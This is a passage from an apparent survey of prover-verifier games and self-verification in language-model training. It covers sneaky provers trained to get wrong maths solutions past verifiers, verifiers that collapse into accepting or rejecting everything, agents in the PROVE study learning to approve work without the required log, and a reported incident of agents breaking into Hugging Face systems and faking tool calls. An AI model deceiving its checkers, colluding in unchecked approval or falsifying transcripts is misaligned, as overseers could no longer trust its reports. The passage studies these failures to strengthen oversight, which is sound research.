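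A cooperative prover never tries to get a false case accepted, so training with one gives the verifier no incentive to check anything. The two can settle on any signal for "yes", much as the selector and predictor in the hotel example could settle on the word "a". A hostile prover can then fool the verifier by sending that signal every time.

The near-perfect scores show what the game can achieve, but not how reliably it does so. On the erasure-channel task, Anil and colleagues kept training until the verifier had learned a complete and sound protocol, so a perfect score there is less surprising. On the image task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs.

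### Language models that check school mathematics

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The prover writes full solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The same prover is prompted to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

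Kirchner and colleagues wanted to make solutions easier for people to check, a property they call legibility. (Researchers use the word differently, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some define it by whether a person can follow the reasoning.) When they trained a prover only to get correct answers, it did very well, but its solutions became long and repetitive and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

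In each round, the verifier trains first. It learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, using the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF and known answers to label the solutions. These come from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The verifier then stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the prover against it. Both models return to their original weights before the next round, so only the mix of solutions used to train the verifier changes between rounds.

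In theory, a verifier that commits first anticipates the prover's best response. In training, it has only learned from attacks on earlier verifiers, and the next prover may find a new attack. Kirchner and colleagues proved that a verifier-first equilibrium of their game is complete and sound, but only for provers that can represent any function from problems to solutions. They acknowledge that training neural networks is not guaranteed to find such an equilibrium.

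The paper tests three rules for rewarding the prover. The table applies each rule to four invented solutions by a helpful prover. The verifier's scores for these solutions average zero. For a sneaky prover, each rule treats incorrect solutions as it treats a helpful prover's correct ones, and vice versa.

| Solution | Verifier score | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
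| Correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

The signed relative rule gives −1 to every solution with a score at or below the average, even a correct one. A helpful prover therefore gets less for an unconvincing correct solution than for a mildly convincing incorrect one. The correctness-gated rule gives −2 to any solution that doesn't fit the prover's role, whatever its score. The theorem requires any solution that fits the role to earn more than any that doesn't. The gated rule essentially meets this requirement. The signed relative rule doesn't, but it worked better in training.

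Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated rule leads the two roles to develop different styles. If helpful solutions are short and nearly always correct, while sneaky ones are long and nearly always incorrect, the verifier can do well by checking length and ignoring the mathematics. To test for such differences, they trained a very small model to distinguish helpful from sneaky solutions. Under the gated rule, it could do so easily throughout training. Under the signed relative rule, it could do so easily in early rounds, but by the last round it did little better than chance. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and they acknowledge that they may not have found the best settings for the gated rule.

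With the signed relative rule, the sneaky prover needed more training each round to write incorrect solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. This could have been a side effect of the two roles sharing weights, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the frozen verifiers, using all three reward rules. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. When it had a thousandth, attackers trained with two of the rules still succeeded until round 4.

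Training the attacker makes this a demanding test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) trained neither model and only prompted Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions. A smaller verifier, Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1 per cent of these answers, or 9.1 per cent when the prompt also mentioned that the verifier was smaller and told the prover to keep its defence convincing. These figures cover only two deceptive strategies, and the paper does not offer them as an estimate of soundness.

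### How large the verifier should be

The game worked similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. One solution to a question about a father's age ended with a sum of money. A verifier this small may be unable to check the mathematics, in which case no complete and sound rule is available to it and the guarantee doesn't apply.

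Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover of the same size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Legibility might also suffer because a large verifier can follow solutions that people can't, so training would do little to make the prover write clearly.

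These limits are somewhat uncertain because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mix for the other sizes. They say they can't rule out that the smallest and largest verifiers would have worked with better settings.

### Training on the verifier's score alone

The score-only rule makes the game similar to the repeated RLHF of the previous section. The prover has no assigned role and is trained only to raise its score, and the verifier is the reward model. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20 per cent, a severe case of overoptimisation. They then added its correct and incorrect solutions from throughout the round to the next verifier's training mix.

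The prover generally took longer to overoptimise in later rounds. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. The smallest verifiers and the one as large as the prover benefited less. Later verifiers were sometimes, but not always, harder to fool for attackers trained with the other two reward rules.

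This is good evidence that a supervisor that keeps learning can limit overoptimisation even without a sneaky prover. But the researchers already knew the answers, so every new solution came with a correct label. Kirchner and colleagues list the need for known answers among the main limitations of their method.

### Whether people found the solutions easier to check

In the main human test, 75 people judged solutions from different stages of training, shown in random order, with up to 45 seconds for each solution. The researchers collected nearly 16,000 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than guessing. Judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and considerably more of them were correct.

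The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at judging them over the rounds, which suggests that whatever fools a small verifier also fools people. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue alone might explain the decline, though practice would have had the opposite effect. The researchers acknowledge this flaw. The human results for score-only training and for the verifier as large as the prover come from the same pilot, and in both cases accuracy didn't change significantly between rounds.

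Training for legibility also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover got fewer problems right than a prover trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They say their method may exaggerate this loss, because the prover has to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. They suggest training one model to find the answer and another to explain it.

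### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, developed this suggestion. By their estimate, the earlier loss left roughly 60 per cent of problems correct instead of 80. In their version, a solver first trains for correct answers alone and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites each of its solutions into a proof that a verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. In its sneaky role, it argues for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct one so that it can avoid it.

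This required a different definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues counted a prover's wrong answers as failures of completeness, which mixes up whether the prover can solve a problem with whether the verifier can check the solution. Kim and Lee call a verifier complete if it accepts all of the faithful translator's proofs that have correct answers. They proved that a verifier-first equilibrium exists exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. If the solver makes a mistake, the faithful translator passes it on and the verifier rejects the proof, so the user still gets a wrong answer but is warned about it.

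The proof again assumes unlimited strategies, and the rewards in training differ from those in the theorem. In the theorem, the faithful translator should make every proof as convincing as possible, including those for the solver's wrong answers, but training penalized a proof of a wrong answer if it was more convincing than average. The penalty seems sensible if the aim is to warn users, but it means the experiment did not train on the game the theorem describes.

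Kim and Lee used fairly small, older models, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as the verifier. They trained for eight rounds on school mathematics and tested on 1,024 new problems. The solver's answers were correct on 57.0 per cent of problems and the translated solutions on 56.9 per cent, while their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3 per cent. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 per cent of cases. The sneaky translator needed more training to produce convincing proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

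The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because the translator's prompt contained the solver's answer and told it to end with that answer, so accuracy was unlikely to fall. The comparison may also be unfair to the ordinary game, whose prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible main cause of that prover's low accuracy.

The paper does not test whether people found the proofs easier to check, though it reports that the proofs generally became shorter and more structured. One of its examples shows why such proofs may still be hard to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. In the final round, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the correct answer, 168. The sneaky translator goes through the same two steps and answers 126. The correct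 proof omits the addition, which is the step that would show a reader why 126 is wrong.

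## Verifiers that learn to accept or reject everything

Kirchner and colleagues had a known answer for every problem, but many tasks have few or no known answers. Running a second model as the verifier also takes a lot of compute. Some researchers therefore train one language model as both generator and verifier. It writes an answer, then receives a new prompt and judges what it wrote. A verifier trained this way can end up accepting every answer or rejecting every answer, and in both cases the generator has nothing left to learn from.

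### Two ways to raise one reward

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Cohere's model Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements, such as "write exactly three bullet points about Paris and avoid the word 'travel'". Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions before training began. The verifier answers the questions one at a time, and the reward is its average rate of saying yes:

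R(x, y) = [v(x, y, c₁) + … + v(x, y, c_K)] / K

Here x is the request, y the answer, c₁ to c_K the questions on the checklist, and v the probability that the verifier outputs yes. If the verifier is accurate, an answer that meets two of the three requirements about Paris scores 2/3.

Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average reward J(θ) over the model's own answers. If generator and verifier share their weights, θ determines both which answers the model gives and how it scores them, so the slope of J has two parts:

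∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)] + E[∇R(x, y)]

The left-hand term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The right-hand term raises the verifier's scores for the answers the model already gives, and it would be zero if the verifier were separate.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The average reward, which is the share of answers accepted, is 0.6. If the model improves until three quarters of its answers are good, the reward rises to 0.75. It also rises to 0.75 if the answers stay the same but the verifier starts accepting 60 per cent of the bad ones. A verifier that accepts everything brings the reward to its maximum of 1, however bad the answers are. Neither role can then do better by changing, so this is an undesirable equilibrium. In ordinary overoptimisation, a policy has to find answers that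 the reward model overrates, whereas here the verifier can start to overrate the answers the policy already gives.

Many training methods treat the scores as fixed when they update the generator, which leaves out the right-hand term. But the update still changes the weights the verifier uses, and nothing in the objective opposes a change towards leniency. Dash and colleagues also point out that the generator and verifier share blind spots. A model that writes four bullet points without noticing may well miss the fourth when it checks.

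Dash and colleagues measured progress with IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. Without safeguards, the model's score fell from 73.9 per cent to 55.1 per cent by step 400, while its measured reward improved. They call this always-yes collapse.

A verifier can be lenient without causing this failure. With a fixed outside model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the verifier, the IFEval score rose to 84.2 per cent after 500 steps, even though GPT-OSS-20B had accepted about 28 per cent of the unmet requirements in a separate check on the starting model's answers. If the verifier's leniency stays fixed, better answers can still score higher than worse ones. In the shared model, however, leniency could grow during training.

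The drop of almost 19 points in accuracy is harder to explain, because a verifier that accepts everything doesn't push the generator in any direction. Accuracy may have fallen before the verifier reached that point, if it started accepting some faults sooner than others and so rewarded worse answers. The runs also had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

### Keeping the verifier strict

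The full method adds two terms to the generator's objective:

J = J_gen + λ_v J_ver − λ_p J_part

J_ver rewards the model for correct verdicts on a fixed set of answers with known labels for each checklist question, and on replay, which consists of the model's own recent answers labeled by its own votes. If the verifier votes eight times on a question, six or more yes votes make it a positive example and three or fewer make it a negative one. The method discards questions with four or five yes votes.

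J_part, the anti-collapse penalty, makes the verifier less likely to vote yes on answers that failed at least one question. Suppose an answer about Paris contains the word "travel", but two of the eight votes on whether it avoids the word are yes. The penalty makes those yes votes less likely. It also makes correct yes votes about the same answer less likely, such as those on whether it has three bullet points, so too heavy a penalty can make the verifier reject good work.

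Replay and the penalty both depend on the verifier's own judgement. Once it accepts everything, no answer counts as failed, so the penalty never applies, and replay labels every answer as correct. Only the examples with known labels could then correct the verifier.

Dash and colleagues built up the method in runs of 100 steps:

| Version | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.89 |
| Known labels, three votes, λ_p = 0.5 | 74.77 |
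| Same, with λ_p = 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Same, with replay added | 76.27 |
| Same, with eight votes | 77.02 |

Replay added 0.7 points, and the extra votes added a little more. Every version used the known labels and some penalty, so the runs don't show what would happen without either. They were also much shorter than the run that collapsed. The best version gained about three points. The run with the fixed outside verifier gained more than ten, but it was five times as long.

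### Labels by majority vote

A model can also produce its own training labels by voting. In a method called TTRL, it writes many solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer counts as correct. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and of ten solutions, three give 15, one gives 12 and the rest each give a different wrong answer. The most common answer is 15, so three wrong solutions earn a reward and the right one doesn't, though the other six correctly earn nothing. Training then makes 15 more common, and once nine solutions give 15 and one gives 12, every solution gets the wrong reward.

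When Pan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95 per cent to about 80. The vote picked the right answer for about 70 per cent of problems and did not improve.

CoVerRL adds a check in which the model that generated the solutions judges up to eight of those with the majority answer. The problem stays in training only if the model accepts more than half of them. The vote also supplies the verifier's training labels, since solutions with the majority answer count as correct and a solution with the rarest answer counts as incorrect.

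Pan and colleagues saw the verifier collapse in a simpler design they built for comparison with CoVerRL, whose own verifier did not collapse. They took PAG, a method in which a model checks its answer and revises it if the check fails, and replaced the known answers with majority votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained this way, came to reject nearly every answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy after revision fell from about 0.45 to almost zero, probably because it kept replacing right answers with wrong ones. The accuracy of its first attempts then collapsed too.

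Unlike in always-yes collapse, the verifier here is rewarded for agreeing with a label, but it can still do well by rejecting everything if most of the labels are "incorrect". If 80% of them are, it is right 80% of the time. Pan and colleagues also attribute the collapse to the variety of wrong solutions. These differ in many ways, while solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble each other, so the model learns mainly what wrong solutions look like. CoVerRL trains the verifier on equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples, so one that always gives the same verdict is right only half the time.

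The balance of correct and incorrect examples also affects whether an update makes the verifier stricter or more lenient. CoVerRL uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each verdict with others in the same group. If p is the share of a group's verdicts that are right, the group pushes the verifier with a strength proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Suppose a verifier that has begun to reject too much accepts only half of the examples labelled correct but rejects 95 per cent of those labelled incorrect. With equal numbers of each, the correct examples push it towards accepting with strength 0.5 and the incorrect ones push it towards rejecting with strength 0.22, so it becomes more lenient. With four times as many incorrect examples, their combined push would be 0.87, and it would become even stricter.

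This correction works only while the verifier still accepts a reasonable share of correct examples. If it accepts 1 per cent of everything, the two opposing pushes each have a strength of about 0.1 and cancel out. Balanced examples can therefore prevent a collapse but may not reverse one. The experiment also doesn't prove that balance fixed the problem, because CoVerRL replaced the comparison's training algorithm, PPO, with GRPO as well.

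CoVerRL raised the same Llama model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 41.0 to 59.3 per cent after revision, compared with 52.2 per cent for TTRL alone. On the small Qwen model, the verifier discarded only about 5 per cent of the right majority answers. It filtered out about 22 per cent of the wrong ones at first and nearly half by the end, but the rest still became training labels.

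The verifier also had to reason before giving its verdict. When Pan and colleagues removed this requirement, the verifier's responses shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 training steps, and it became much less accurate.

### Middling scores and empty programs

Reliable labels do not rule out a collapse. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 programming problems that came with tests. The model writes several programs for a problem, and a program earns a reward if it passes every test. The same model then receives two of the programs and gives each a score, which the system converts to a value v between 0 and 1. The tests also determine the verifier's reward. With y = 1 for a program that passes and y = 0 for one that fails, the verifier earns, for each program,

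1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

Its reward is the average over the two programs.

Singh and colleagues needed the 0.2 limit because, without it, the verifier learned to score everything at about 0.5. Suppose the verifier estimates that a program has a 60 per cent chance of being correct. Without the limit, a score of 1 earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. The middling score gives up only 0.1 on average and avoids the risk of earning nothing, but it can't be used to tell which program is better. With the limit, a score of 0.5 earns zero and a score of 1 still earns 0.6 on average.

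The generator could collapse too. If both programs in a pair are wrong, the verifier is rewarded for giving them low scores, which is easiest when they are empty or obviously broken. The generator gets no reward for an empty program, so training would not encourage a separate generator to write one. But a single model that fills both roles also receives the verifier's reward, and can raise its total by writing programs that are easy to reject. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

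With both fixes, joint training improved the generator as well as the verifier. Compared with a model trained only to write programs, the jointly trained model solved 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points more problems on its first attempt on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 8.7 points more on another test, CodeContests. Both models had a budget of eight outputs per problem, which the jointly trained model split between writing and judging.

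### Frozen verifiers fall behind

Freezing the verifier would keep it from drifting towards accepting or rejecting everything, but in these experiments, a verifier that stopped adapting to the generator usually contributed less.

When Pan and colleagues froze CoVerRL's verifier, the small Qwen model scored 64.6 per cent on MATH500 both before and after revision. With the full method, it scored 69.0 per cent before revision and 71.9 after. TTRL, which has no verifier, reached about 65 per cent, so the frozen verifier added nothing on this test. It helped somewhat on AMC, a set of competition problems, where the model scored 34.4 per cent after revision, compared with 30.9 for TTRL and 38.6 for the full method.

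Singh and colleagues compared joint training with a version that still updated the verifier during training, but only on programs the starting model had written beforehand, not on the generator's newer ones. The jointly trained version did better on all three programming tests.

In the checklist experiments, a fixed copy of the starting model also made a poor verifier. After 200 steps, the generator scored 73.83 per cent on IFEval, almost the same as before training. Under the same conditions, a generator trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the fixed verifier scored 82.41 per cent.

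The case against freezing the verifier applies mainly when it starts out no better than the generator. It then has to improve during training to be useful, which exposes it to drift. A company with access to a much stronger model may do better to use that model as a fixed verifier, at least until the generator learns to exploit its mistakes.

### When unchecked approval pays

In the experiments so far, verifiers became too lenient or too strict through training. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a verifier that becomes lenient while its weights stay the same. In each of ten rounds, two agents running Qwen3.6-27B complete their own tasks, exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of how the other did its task. But the logs run to thousands of characters and the messages can carry only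 about a thousand in total, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject every time.

After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct, and each correct verdict earns 10 points. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it without checking earns 10p points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). At p = 0.7, accepting earns 7 points and rejecting earns 3. Accepting earns more whenever p is above one half, and its advantage grows as the agents become more competent. In this experiment p was about 0.87, so an agent that followed the rule usually learned that its verdict had been wrong.

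The agents write private notes after each round and keep them in memory. In a typical case, an agent rejects twice, reads both times that it was wrong, and writes that it should no longer insist on the log. No agent accepted unchecked work in the first round, but all had by the sixth. Over the ten rounds, both agents accepted without the log 65 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although it requires no agreement between the agents.

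An obvious remedy is a larger penalty for accepting wrong work. Suppose a verdict that matches the truth earns 1 and any other verdict earns −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting wrong work. Rejecting unchecked work then pays better only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty has to exceed 2.7 at p = 0.7, 11.4 at p = 0.87, and 36 at p = 0.95. The designer would have to know how often the agents are right and keep raising the penalty as they improve.

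Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| What the agent received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |
| Complete log, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work wrong | −1 | 1 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whatever p is. At p = 0.7, approving without checking used to earn 7 points out of 10, but now it always earns −1. An agent that obtains the log and judges the work correctly earns 1, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy either. A simple program counts the log as received if at least 99 per cent of its text appears in the messages.

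Both agents used the same weights, and training took 192 interactions of six rounds each, some of which allowed messages long enough to include the log. The agents still read the old, misleading feedback throughout. On new tasks, the share of rounds in which both accepted the work without the log fell from 65 per cent to 1 per cent. When they received a complete log, they accepted the work in 92.3 per cent of cases, almost the same as before, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted unchecked work in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts.

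Shared weights caused a problem here too. Training the agents as reviewers but not on their own tasks lowered the share of tasks they solved from 85.8 per cent to 80.8 per cent after four updates. When training included those tasks, they solved 86.7 per cent and collusion fell further.

This remedy works only where a program can tell whether the evidence is there. A program can check whether a log arrived, but no string check can establish whether a quoted tax rule supports an answer. The agents must also be unable to tamper with the evidence. Luo and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

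### The outside signal in each design

| Design | Outside signal about the verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights without safeguards (Dash and colleagues) | None, though an outside model wrote the checklists | Collapsed: IFEval 73.9% to 55.1% |
| Shared weights with safeguards (Dash and colleagues) | Examples with known labels | Gained: 73.9% to 77.0% |
| Majority votes with PAG (Pan and colleagues) | None | Collapsed: accuracy about 0.45 to near zero |
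| CoVerRL (Pan and colleagues) | None | Gained: MATH500 41.0% to 59.3% |
| V1 (Singh and colleagues) | Tests for every program | Gained: 2.7 to 8.7 points over training the generator alone |
| PROVE (Luo and colleagues) | A check that the log arrived, and known task answers | Gained: collusion 65% to 1% |

Both collapses happened without an outside signal about the verdicts, but that doesn't fully explain them. CoVerRL's labels were no better than those of the design that learned to reject everything, yet it still improved. Good labels weren't enough either, since V1 had tests for every program and still needed a different reward and different pairs.

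CoVerRL's success also depends on the subject matter. In mathematics, a model's wrong answers often differ from each other, so the most common answer is a reasonable guess. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a tax question, the vote would label that mistake as correct, and the verifier would learn to accept it.

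## A program writer and a test writer

A majority vote can label a common mistake as correct, but a program's output doesn't depend on what models expect it to be. Some researchers therefore train one model to write programs and another to write tests for them, and compute the rewards by running the programs on the tests. A unit test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. The test-writing model has to predict that output and can get it wrong, so when a program fails a test, running the code doesn't show whether the program or the test is at fault.

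### What each reward encourages

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. One program is correct, while another starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one, so it wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative. The program writer earns 1 for each test its program passes. The table shows each program's results on four tests and the test writer's total reward from both programs under three rules.

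| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | 1 per failure | 1 per pass | 1 for separating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: [1, 2, 3] gives 3 | Passes | Passes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Revealing: [−5, −2] gives −2 | Passes | Fails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invalid: [1, 2, 3] gives 4 | Fails | Fails | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed: [−5, −2] gives 0 | Fails | Passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A tester that gets a reward of 1 per failure does best with the invalid test. Both programs fail that test, so the program writer's reward doesn't favour the correct one. This is close to the arrangement Barak first described in 2022, in which the tester maximises the number of bugs it finds.

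Rewarding the tester when programs pass favours the easy test, which both the correct and the faulty program pass. The faulty program and the easy test then form an undesirable equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching. The tester already gets its maximum reward, and the program writer would get the same reward of 1 for a correct program.

The last rule rewards a test only if the correct program passes it and the faulty one fails, so only the revealing test earns the reward. Applying the rule requires knowing which program is correct. Without that knowledge, the reversed test, which the faulty program passes and the correct one fails, would earn the same reward because it separates the two programs just as well.

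### Known tests as the outside signal

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that uses a version of the separating rule. For each of about 4,500 contest problems, a single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and a computer runs every program on every test. Each problem also comes with known tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them. The model's reward for writing a program is the number of known tests the program passes.

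If every correct program passes a new test, the tester earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If even one correct program fails, the tester loses a point for each wrong program that passes. Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. If all 6 pass and 7 of the 10 wrong programs fail, the tester earns 7 points. If one of the 6 fails and 4 wrong programs pass, the tester loses 4 points. In the table's example, the revealing test would earn 1 point, the reversed test −1, and the easy and invalid tests 0.

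This reward comes from a common way of using generated tests, which is to write several programs and keep the one that passes the most. Let p be the probability that a generated test is right, a the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every right test and, by assumption, fails every wrong one. Its average lead over a wrong program is then, per test,

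μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, enough tests will almost certainly favour the correct program, but if μ is negative, more tests make the choice worse. μ can be negative when a model misreads a problem the same way in both roles, because its wrong programs then pass its wrong tests and b is high. For example, μ is −0.06 when p = 0.4, a = 0.4 and b = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points. The accuracy of picking the best of 16 programs with 16 generated tests rose by 9.0 points. They also tried a simpler reward that gave full credit to any test that all the correct programs passed, including easy tests. With this reward, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per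 cent with the full reward.

In CURE, the tester learns from the program writer's mistakes, but the program writer's reward comes only from the known tests, so the tester can affect the program writer only through their shared weights. The results therefore give little evidence about whether a program writer would drift along with a tester that supplied its rewards. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model using generated tests, and it improved about as much as it did with known tests. However, the tester in that run had already finished training, so the two could not drift together.

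### A reference solution for every problem

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) trains a program writer and a test writer as separate models, with each model's reward depending on the other's output. The method, UTRL, has a reference solution to each of its 15,249 problems and first drops every test that the reference solution fails, which removes invalid and reversed tests. The test writer's main reward is the share of the program writer's solutions that fail at least one remaining test. The program writer's reward is the share of the remaining tests that its solution passes. These rewards are opposed, but the test writer can't increase its reward with a false test. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that this kind of adversarial training still depends on a reference.

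The tester also earns a reward for the share of its tests that are valid. A tester that wrote a single trivial test could otherwise earn the full reward, so Lee and colleagues set a minimum number of tests and divide the number of valid tests by that minimum if the tester writes fewer. If the minimum were 10, one valid test would earn 0.1 instead of 1.

Both models started as Qwen3-4B. To compare testers, Lee and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-8B, write 32 programs per problem and kept the program that passed the most tests:

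| Source of the tests | Chosen program fully correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B trained to imitate known tests | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with UTRL | 14.9 |
| The benchmark's own tests | 20.3 |

The program writer also improved, solving 15.3 per cent of problems on its first attempt. A model trained on known tests solved 15.9 per cent, and one trained on GPT-4o's tests stayed below 12 per cent.

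UTRL alternates between training the program writer and training the test writer. The tester's main reward levelled off at 0.626 in the first round. Once the program writer had caught up, the same tester's reward was only 0.375, and further training raised it to 0.447. A third round brought no notable improvement. The drop to 0.375 could mean that the new programs had subtler bugs or that more of them were correct. It is also unclear whether the pair had reached an equilibrium by the third round. Lee and colleagues believe a larger tester would keep improving for longer. If so, the tester's ability limited progress, rather than the game between the two models.

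A 7-billion-parameter model trained with UTRL on the same amount of contest data as CURE wrote tests that led to a correct program for 14.1 per cent of problems, compared with 9.7 per cent for CURE's tests. But CURE needs known tests and UTRL needs reference solutions, and each method avoids the other's data because it is costly to collect.

### Letting the tester read the program

A tester that can read a program can write tests that target its weaknesses. Wang, Yan and colleagues (*Code-A1*, 2026; a different group from CURE's) worried that a single model in both roles would use this access to write easy tests for its own programs, so they trained two models with opposed rewards. They checked each test against a reference solution and corrected its expected output if necessary.

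Half of the tester's reward is the share of its tests that were valid before correction. The other half depends on how difficult the tests are. If the program passes a share h of the tests that earlier programs failed and a share n of the new tests, the difficulty reward is (1 + h − n)/2. For example, it is 0.6 when h = 0.6 and n = 0.4. The program writer's reward is the average of h and n, so it loses reward for reintroducing old bugs even if it passes the new tests.

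Changing the balance between validity and difficulty produced milder forms of the failures in the first table. Wang and colleagues scored testers by multiplying the accuracy of their tests by the share of planted bugs they caught. Their smallest tester scored 7.14 when validity and difficulty had equal weight. With all the weight on difficulty, training became unstable and the score fell to 3.94, even though the reference solution was still correcting wrong answers. The tester settled on trivial tests when all the weight was on validity.

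The program writers did slightly better than models trained on the dataset's own tests. Averaged over three benchmarks, the smallest model scored 57.0 per cent, compared with 56.2 when trained on the dataset's tests and 51.2 before training. The largest scored 70.7, compared with 70.4 and 68.4. The paper calls the dataset's tests human-annotated, but the dataset's title describes it as synthetic, so the comparison may not be with careful human testing.

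It is less clear that using two models prevented collusion. The single-model version never saw the programs it was testing, so the experiment didn't measure whether it would have colluded if it had. When Wang and colleagues also hid the programs from the separate tester, the smallest program writer scored 55.0 per cent, slightly below the single model's 55.9. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the tester read the programs. Using two models may still be what prevents collusion when the tester can read them, but that remains to be tested.

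### Crashes instead of expected outputs

In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), the tester writes only inputs, so it doesn't need to predict outputs. An input counts as good if it makes some programs, but not all, crash or run too long, and bad if no program fails. The system discards any input on which every program fails, since it is probably invalid. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary generated tests stop being informative once programs pass nearly all the cases whose answers the model can work out, whereas crashes can still expose bugs.

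This rule misses any bug that doesn't cause a crash. Both programs for the largest number run normally on [−5, −2], so the tester would earn no reward for that input. A program writer could also learn to catch every error and print something arbitrary, a risk that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Known tests limit this risk, because the model trains on a program only if it passes at least 80 per cent of them. The program has to run without crashing on only 30 per cent of the tester's inputs.

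Training raised the share of CodeContests problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt from 41.7 to 46.7 per cent. In a separate comparison, replacing the trained tester with a random one lowered the score from 34.8 to 30.7 per cent. It is hard to say how much the trained tester contributed, because the full method's 34.8 per cent in that comparison is well below its main result and even below the untrained model's 41.7.

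### What running the code leaves open

Execution has an advantage over a learned judge. Training can make a verifier accept everything, even a program that crashes, but it can't make execution more lenient, and a confident comment in the code doesn't change what the program returns. Execution takes computing time, however, and *RM -RF* (2026) proposes a reward model that evaluates tests without running them. A tester trained against such a model could learn to exploit its errors, as a policy does in RLHF.

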